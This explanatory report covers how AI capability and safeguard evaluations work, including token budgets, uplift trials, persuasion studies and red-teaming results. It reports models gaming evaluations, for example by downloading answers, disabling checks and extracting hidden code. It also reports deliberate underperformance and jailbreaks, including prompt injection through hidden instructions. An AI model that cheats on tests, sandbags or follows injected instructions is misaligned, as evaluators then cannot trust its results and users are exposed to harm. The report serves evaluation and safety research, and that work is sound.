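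The token budget can greatly change an evaluation's conclusions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it. AISI also measures a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of expert human work, at which a model has a given chance of success. For the best recent models, the horizon for an 80 per cent chance rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The longest task in the suite in May 2026 was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, but the larger budget still increased the result several times over.

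Giving a model more tokens raises its scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models with much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and by a similar amount on a sample of only 12 research-level maths problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a budget several hundred times the usual one made almost no difference.

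In half of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submitted answer was correct and let it try again. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. An attacker breaking into a network gets such feedback because he can see whether he has gained access. Somebody following a model's instructions for making a toxin may get none until it is too late to correct a mistake. The feedback in a test therefore needs to match what would be available in the situation the claim describes.

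AISI now recommends reporting a curve that shows how the score changes with the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. Irregular also proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If each run costs $10 and the model completes the task 30 per cent of the time, each success costs about $33, which a criminal could compare with a human hacker's fee.

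### What ten attempts can show

The same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The Network notes that some variation remains even at the setting meant to minimise it, and recommends running each item several times. Evaluators then have to decide how to combine the results.

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of single attempts therefore has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Researchers call this measure "pass@k". It is relevant when an attacker can try repeatedly without anyone noticing. If the target's owner locks the attacker out after one failure, the relevant figure is the single-attempt rate of 10 per cent.

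An average across tasks is not enough to calculate pass@k. A model could average 10 per cent because it succeeds one time in ten on every task, or because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. With ten attempts at each task, the first model would solve about 65 per cent of tasks, while the second would still solve 10 per cent. Evaluators should publish results for each task, or at least how widely the results vary between tasks.

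Small numbers of attempts leave a great deal open, as the exact 95 per cent limits in this table show.

| Successes | Attempts | Observed rate | True rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | up to 26% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | up to 1% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

For the rows without a success, the table gives a one-sided upper limit. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent has a chance of 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or about 5 per cent, of failing ten times in a row. Ten failures in a test are thus compatible with a model that would give an attacker about a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts.

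The last two rows are real results from The Last Ones. The exercise has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported 6 of 10 for a later version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

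The successes show that the model can complete the exercise, but how often it does so is uncertain, and so is its improvement over the earlier version. If both versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 37 per cent of such comparisons. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version. The newer version also finished a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one could not, and this supports AISI's view that the newer version is stronger.

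Counting completed steps gets more information out of each expensive run. In its first report, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

These intervals don't account for the differences between the exercise and a real company. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the exercise did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

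More attempts at one exercise do not solve this problem, because they show only how a model does on that exercise. A claim about similar networks in general requires testing on many different networks, and AISI had two. NIST has published statistical models that can often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely, and tried them on the results of 22 language models, but these methods cannot make up for having too few tasks.

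### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators have to read at least some of the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, to find out how a score came about. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) extends this to everything the agent starts with, does and produces. Transcripts can also show that the test is at fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how researchers used a transcript-reading tool to find benchmarks with unsolvable problems.

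Evaluators can't read thousands of long transcripts in full, so they sample them and often have another language model search the rest. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper by AISI and CAISI, suggests starting with runs that look odd. The table combines some of the paper's warning signs with others from the Network's guidance.

| What the evaluator finds | Likely explanation | Error in the score |
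|---|---|---|
| Runs that end at the token limit | The budget was too small | Too low |
| Tool errors or answers in the wrong format | A fault in the set-up | Too low |
| Refusals, including subtle ones | Safeguards were still on | Too low as a measure of ability |
| Success after suspiciously few steps | A shortcut or a leaked answer | Too high |
| Success on hard tasks and failure on easier ones | Leaked answers to the hard tasks, or faults in the easy ones | Either way |

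Cheating by models has become a serious problem in testing. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has built it. They found two kinds in CAISI's older transcripts. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer during the test. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise and submitted the flag from it. In "grader gaming", the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. For example, o4-mini disabled a software check instead of repairing the fault that the check had exposed.

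Successful cheating was fairly rare in those transcripts, which CAISI published in late 2025. It occurred in at least 0.1 to 4.8 per cent of runs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. Failed attempts were much more common. AISI has since found in a study of cyber tests that every model it examined tried to cheat. The Decoder reports that AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed the behaviour largely to how developers train their models. AISI added that "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

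Whether a shortcut should count as a success depends on the claim being tested. In one CAISI test, GPT-4o had to take a server offline by exploiting a particular software flaw, but it flooded the server with endless random data instead. This is a failure if the claim is about the model's ability to exploit known flaws, but it disproves the claim that the model cannot take a server offline.

### Eleven hours or 270

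The clearest example of how much this choice can matter comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the time horizons of AI models on software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The hours refer to how long a person would need for the task, so a horizon of ten hours does not mean that the model can run for ten hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

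METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end.

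The estimates diverge widely because a few long tasks largely determine the result. If the model fails them, its success rate drops below half within the range of the test, but if it passes them, the calculation extends the curve far beyond the longest task. Excluding these tasks removes the evidence about long tasks. The measurement is rough even in easier cases. METR gave the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

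METR considers none of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The 11.3-hour figure follows from a rule METR set in advance, but it probably understates the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It inferred this from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, but METR's own test did not establish the conclusion.

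A better measurement would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. Hamin and Edelman recommend this, along with stating the rules clearly in the prompt. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat.

### When "cannot do it" is a sound conclusion

A success proves that a model can do a task, provided the transcript shows no cheating. A failure can have causes other than inability, and an evaluator has to rule them out before claiming that the model can't do the task. The evaluator should try to elicit the ability as well as the strongest attacker covered by the claim could, and the score should have stopped rising as the budget increased. The transcripts should show the model making real attempts and going wrong at a step that the harm requires. Failure on easier versions of the task strengthens the claim.

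Evaluators should state the limits of their conclusions. For example, an evaluator might write that the model, given a command line and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, made one attempt at each of 300 varied tasks and failed them all, so its success rate on tasks like these is probably below 1 per cent. Three hundred failed attempts at a single task would support the same figure for that task only.

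Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, an exercise built around operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The transcripts showed that it had got stuck in the ordinary office network, so in April AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. By May the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

Deliberate failure is harder to rule out. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Repeating the test does not solve this problem, because the model could fail on purpose every time.

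Even a sound negative result applies only to the version and set-up tested. In 2024, AISI listed changes that call for new tests, including a significant model update, a new tool such as web search, the ability to handle longer texts, and a service that lets customers train the model further. Outsiders can also overturn the result by publishing a better scaffold or a new way round the safeguards. Falling prices have a similar effect because they let attackers afford more computing power.

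A claim about frontier models in general goes out of date even sooner. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a harmful task four times longer than the best model can handle today would be within reach after two doublings, or a little over nine months. AISI does not treat the trend as a forecast, but the next two models it tested, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend.

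## Measuring what people can do with a model's help

AISI's trend concerns models that attack computer networks on their own. Somebody who wants to make a pathogen has to do the physical work themselves, and a model can only advise them. How much the advice helps depends on whether they ask useful questions and notice mistakes in the answers. An uplift study measures how much it helps by comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't.

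Organisations define "uplift" differently, which makes studies harder to compare. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AISI uses it for help in causing real-world harm, while RAND, an American research organisation, uses it for any improvement in human performance. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no human participants.

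### How the comparison works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers that worry them and assign them at random to two groups, so that talent and determination differ between the groups only by chance. One group gets the model, and the other gets ordinary internet access, because an attacker without a model could still use a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition in which the model does the task alone, to show whether people contribute anything or just pass on its answers.

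Both groups attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills as the harmful one. Researchers can't check this substitute directly against the harmful task, because that would mean asking volunteers to make a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating how similar tasks are on features such as complexity and required expertise, and testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In an appendix, they accept a correlation as low as 0.25, which would leave about 94 per cent of the variation unexplained.

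The researchers also register their main outcome in advance. Otherwise, they could measure many outcomes and present any "significant" one as the finding. If a study has 20 independent measures and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level is about 64 per cent.

Uplift can be a difference or a ratio. If a model raises the success rate from 1 to 3 per cent, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 2 percentage points. If it raises the rate from 40 to 60 per cent, the ratio is 1.5, but among 1,000 people who try, the model adds 200 successes, compared with 20 in the first case. When nobody succeeds without the model but somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign of a new danger that needs the closest scrutiny. But one lucky participant in a small study could produce an infinite ratio,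 so a report should always give both success rates.

People in the comparison group can also get help from a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that they may use a commercial model after hours, and that a bonus for good results gives them a reason to do so.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only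 the internet, with AI tools, messaging and email blocked on their devices, though four later reported occasionally using AI.

The participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were non-pathogenic, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate so that the results did not together form a working procedure. Participants received goals but no instructions. An independent statistician assigned them to groups using NIST's public source of random numbers. Participants knew their group, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

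The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them, as did five of the 76 without. Most of the other measures tended to favour the people with models.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval, where reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
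| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| All three core tasks, later estimate | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, later estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Of the three direct comparisons, only the one among regular attenders was statistically significant. It is also less reliable than the others, because people who kept coming may differ from those who dropped out, and random assignment does not protect against that. The last two rows come from a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in individual skill. Hong and colleagues turned to it after low completion rates left their planned analysis with few completions to compare. It gives a probability of about 86 per cent that the AI models help at least somewhat with a typical task.

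The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a smaller pilot, recommends recording progress step by step like this rather than giving a single verdict on whether uplift occurred. Such a record shows where people get stuck. It also captures partial progress, which matters because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve.

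Forty per cent of the participants with access to the models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped diagnose the problem. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial therefore measured what novices could do with the models after four hours of training. A determined attacker with months to practise might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

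### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

A significance test measures how easily chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one observed. In this trial, chance could easily have done so, but it could also have hidden a real benefit. The interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the comparison group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The trial was too small for a task this hard. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rate without models was 6.6 per cent, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, to a rate of roughly 12 per cent. It would have needed about 440 people in each group for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the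 success rate itself.

The result is more informative about very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and the interval excludes an increase that large. A fair conclusion is that mid-2025 models did not multiply these novices' chances by five but may or may not have doubled them.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for claims of safety. Before a study, researchers state the largest uplift they would tolerate, and they claim that a model is below this limit only if the data rule out a larger uplift. The trial would have supported that claim with a limit of three, but not with a limit of two.

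Specialists disagree about how strict the statistical tests should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, to guard against false findings. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05 and want only mild corrections for multiple comparisons, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Their argument is stronger for safety testing, but if a government has to justify delaying a product, the developer will probably argue for the stricter threshold.

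### Desk work, and newer models

Novices gain much more from models when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval: 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had results from experts working without models, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

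One explanation for the gap between desk and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio reanalysed the 2025 trial's transcripts and found another explanation, which is that the models had frequently given wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. But the reanalysis did not test whether novices could act on the better advice. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so the best direct evidence concerns models that were current in the summer of 2025.

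### Models against expert persuaders

A persuasion study by AISI and the University of Oxford, first published in June 2026, uses similar methods to answer a different question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with skilled people instead of giving people a model to work with. The comparison indicates what a political campaign might gain by replacing its human persuaders with models.

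Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which it was. A control group chatted with a model about something neutral, to show how much ratings change without an attempt to persuade. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

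Compared with the neutral chat, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95 per cent interval 3.1 to 6.1). When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at human speed and length, the models were no longer more persuasive than debaters who had since had extra coaching. The models seem to persuade by fitting many factual claims into a conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

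In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the neutral chat, and a model raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the model had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so the experiments don't show how the models would compare with a friend or a canvasser at the door.

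These estimates are much more precise than those from the laboratory, partly because there were about 1,000 conversations with each class of human persuader. The 100-point scale also helped because it records even small changes of mind, whereas a pass-or-fail task that 94 per cent of people fail discards most of the information about what they did. The researchers could also measure persuasion directly, with modest stakes, instead of relying on a substitute.

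### Slow trials and fast releases

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, in an essay for METR (2026). He considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a greater obstacle than money, since a leading set of biology test questions cost even more to develop, an estimated $2.9 million. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

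Hong and colleagues gave participants the three companies' new models as they were released, including GPT-5 in the last weeks. A real attacker would upgrade too, but the result then can't be attributed to any single version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version. This gives a clearer result, but people may have stopped using that model by the time the study is published. Hong and colleagues' study was published six months after its last session.

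Righetti proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the trial has its participants. The plan assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if the results are worrying, so it does not work for models that anyone can download and keep.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the gaps by predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running a human trial when the prediction crosses a set limit. There is not yet enough data to do this reliably. Their review lists nine public evaluations of people or teams using models for harmful tasks. Four do not give a sample size, and only one shares its data. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in three of them, with uplift ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32, the first two for similar planning tasks. The difference between Zhang's desk results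 and Hong's laboratory results also suggests that benchmarks could predict the wrong thing.

Ethical limits make the most worrying studies the hardest to run. An ethics board approved the laboratory trial, and an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts authorised its publication. AISI withholds most of the persuasion transcripts, partly because they could help someone train a more persuasive model. A trial of whether models help experts design new weapons would need participants with rare expertise and a way to score work that nobody has done before, and a successful design could be dangerous.

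### What a trial could add to an agreement

Two governments can accept the same benchmark score and still disagree about whether anyone could use the knowledge it measures to do harm. A trial addresses that disagreement directly by measuring how many more people succeed with a model's help. It also measures how many succeed without a model, which Righetti notes had been a major point of dispute. That baseline remains useful after the models in the trial are obsolete.

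The design also suits parties who do not trust each other. They can agree on the task, the outcome and the largest tolerable uplift before the experiment starts. Assigning participants to groups with public random numbers lets either side check that nobody deliberately put the stronger ones together, and assessors from both countries could judge the samples without knowing who had used a model. The developer would have to provide access to the model without safeguards, but would not have to hand over its files. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to register the plans securely and review them before data collection, and regulators to require a review when uplift exceeds a fixed ratio.

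An agreement that used any such ratio would have to specify the task and the group of people. With a limit of three, the desk study's estimate of 4.16 would have triggered a review, but the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 would not.

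## Red-teaming and the testing of safeguards

Unlike the volunteers in the Cambridge laboratory trial, the public gets models with several layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that scan conversations and stop harmful answers, and suspend the accounts of users who keep making such requests. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these layers. A red team tries to find jailbreaks before criminals do, and what it finds depends heavily on its skill, its access and how long it looks.

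### Planning an exercise

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers. They first state what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. They then list the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, make a plan for regular retesting, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI wants outsiders either to collect some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has collected.

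The first step matters most for red-teaming, because an instruction to "look for problems with biology" could mean almost anything. A usable brief might state that someone with no laboratory training, an ordinary paid account and three months to work should not be able to get accurate step-by-step help with any of 50 listed tasks. This specifies the harm and the attacker's skill and resources.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the choice of harm affects what counts as a failure. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" on its own scale for cyber capability. The company's cyber scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a major intrusion into international financial systems. For biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help as problems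 arise. If that is right, one leaked answer is a minor finding in biology but could be a disaster in cybersecurity if it contains a working attack on critical software.

Planners also have to decide how much the testers may see. OpenAI's red-teamers could read Astra's written reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users cannot. This access makes the search for attacks faster. Outsiders may not be able to find the same attacks, but a search that fails despite such access is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than one that fails without it.

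The exercise may end after a fixed number of hours, at the first serious failure, or when the team has found nothing new for some time. Stopping early can change the conclusion. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and acts on a user's behalf. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time and could have given a sophisticated attacker remote control of the computers the agent was using.

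Grading a jailbreak means checking both whether the model complied and how well it still performs the task, because a jailbreak can also make a model less capable. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden help an attack unlocked, then how much of its skill the model kept. For cyberattacks, it measured the remaining skill with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known browser flaws into working attacks.

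After a repair, testers should repeat the original attack, try close variations and then look for new attacks, since a filter that recognises one attack may miss another. They should also check that the repair has not blocked legitimate users, because a system that refused everything would stop every harmful request but be useless. In SecureBio's tests with safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent.

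### Exploring and measuring

Some red-teaming is open-ended. Testers follow their curiosity and produce a list of problems, including some that nobody had thought to look for. The list does not show how common the problems are, because the testers did not sample anything, and its length depends mostly on how hard they looked.

Testing a specific safeguard is closer to an experiment. The team fixes the version, the forbidden requests, the attackers' budget and the definition of success, then counts the successful attacks. The team can compare the result with a later one if it repeats the test in the same way, but the test covers only failures that somebody anticipated.

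Developers need both kinds, but they have promised little of the first. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the safety policies of 12 developers and found that most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The ratings cover only written policies, so some companies may do more exploring than they promise.

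Even a carefully counted result is hard to interpret without knowing how the test prompts were produced. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacking models wrote to get past earlier GPT models, and says that it therefore expected those models to do badly. If the 91.5 per cent comes from prompts like these, part of the gap arises because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training, which is a sensible way to check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. These tests don't show how Astra would respond if somebody spent a month developing attacks against it.

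### Three measures

The most common measure is the share of attacks that succeed, which depends on how many attempts count as one attack. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools, tested whether hostile instructions hidden in material that Astra reads could make it act against its user. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally hard, a single attempt against Astra would succeed only about 0.6 per cent of the time, and a developer could publish either figure.

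For some tests, OpenAI plots a curve of results against the number of attempts allowed, as AISI recommends for capability scores. The model succeeds at *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*.

AISI measures how many hours experts need to find a serious failure. This is closer to what a government wants to know, which is how much work an attacker would have to do. But the result depends on the experts' skill, and it is a poor guide to the effort later attackers would need, because one person can spend weeks finding an attack that others then copy in minutes.

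The third measure is breadth. A "universal" jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests without a new search for each, is much more useful to an attacker than one that works for a single question. AISI also checks whether the jailbroken model's answers are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

### Two budgets, two verdicts

Suppose a developer hires two teams to test the same version of a model. Both teams receive the same 50 forbidden requests, and both count an attack as a serious failure if it gets usable answers to at least 40 of them.

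The small team has two people for a week, or 80 person-hours. They make 2,000 attempts without success and report that the safeguards held. The large team has ten people for eight weeks, or 3,200 person-hours. After 1,100 person-hours and 40,000 attempts, they find an attack that works on 46 of the 50 requests. They stop and report that the safeguards failed.

The success rates hardly differ. The small team succeeded in none of its 2,000 attempts, and the large team succeeded in 46 of 40,000, or about 0.1 per cent. The small team's result rules out only rates above roughly 0.15 per cent, so the two results are compatible. The large team could also truthfully report a success rate of 92 per cent by counting only attempts that used the attack that worked.

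The difference in effort explains the opposite verdicts. Suppose teams of this quality find one serious failure per 1,000 hours on average, with the same chance in every hour. The probability of finding at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e<sup>−*t*/1000</sup>, which is about 8 per cent for 80 hours and 96 per cent for 3,200. The small team was therefore likely to find no serious failure even if the safeguards could not stop a serious attacker.

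A developer worried about a teenager who might spend a weekend on an attack might reasonably rely on the small team. A developer worried about a criminal group should rely on the large team. One person can do 1,000 hours of work in about six months, and the group could then sell the attack to people who had done none of that work.

OpenAI's testing of Astra looks somewhat similar. Its own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software attacks, and the company says it put mitigations in place. One part of that work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard type of chip, or about 23 years on one chip. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's account of their testing does not give the hours they spent. They had less access, and OpenAI does not say whether its own findings met the same criteria, so the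 difference in results cannot be attributed to budget alone.

### AISI's figures

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The table gives the times AISI has published for finding these jailbreaks, along with a later result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported by The Decoder.

| System | Forbidden requests | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
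|---|---|---|
| The earlier of two leading systems from 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness |
| The later one, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours, with a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Malicious cyber activity | 6 hours |

The UK government presented the trends report as evidence of "huge strides" in safeguards. The effort needed to break them rose roughly fortyfold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. That is some progress, but the figures come from two systems that AISI does not name, and they concern biology, which is among the best-defended subjects. AISI found that some other recent systems still failed against basic, widely available attacks. Models also answered some harmful requests without any attack.

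The six hours for GPT-5.5 do not show that safeguards got worse in 2026 either, because AISI tested a different set of requests and generally finds safeguards outside biology easier to defeat. To measure a trend, it would need to keep the requests, the attackers' skill and the standard of success the same across models.

More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared the results of a public attack competition with models' scores on a science benchmark and found that capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into building and testing their defences. This is encouraging for an agreement between governments, since it suggests that a company with weak safeguards could improve them by putting more effort into them.

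Expert hours may soon become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a computer does most of the searching, testers should report the amount of computing used as well as the human time, as OpenAI partly did for Astra.

### Is it mostly for show?

Critics have a good case. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined stopped a release. Vaccaro and colleagues say that companies do much of this testing in private and publish summaries too brief for anyone to repeat the tests. The Astra card is far longer than most, but its public account of the new jailbreaks does not say how many there were or how long each took to find. OpenAI keeps further detail in an internal report, partly because attackers could use it. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders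 have to trust the company's account.

The best evidence against the critics is that companies have fixed flaws that testers found. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them. Between May and August 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards while the company strengthened them, which produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering and how it enforced its policies, and further trained the programs that monitor conversations. By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack by then required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finding one.

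Anthropic made similar repairs. AISI and CAISI tested several versions of its "Constitutional Classifiers", the filters that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that Anthropic changed the design of the safeguards and improved particular filters as a result.

These accounts come mostly from companies that benefit from telling them, but they describe specific faults and fixes, and the government bodies involved could have contradicted them. Red-teaming that leads to such fixes has practical value.

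The GPT-5.5 test shows that the process can fail at the retest. AISI's attack worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The update may well have worked, but a government that required a successful retest before release would not have had one.

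Both sides of the dispute are right about different uses of red-teaming. All the documented repairs followed tests that the safeguards failed, which is good evidence that red-teaming helps developers improve their products. Critics mainly object to using it to certify safety, and the evidence for that use is much weaker. OpenAI thinks any model built with current methods will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Red-teaming can support a claim about how slow and expensive they are to find, but not a claim that none exist.

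### What a clean report permits one to say

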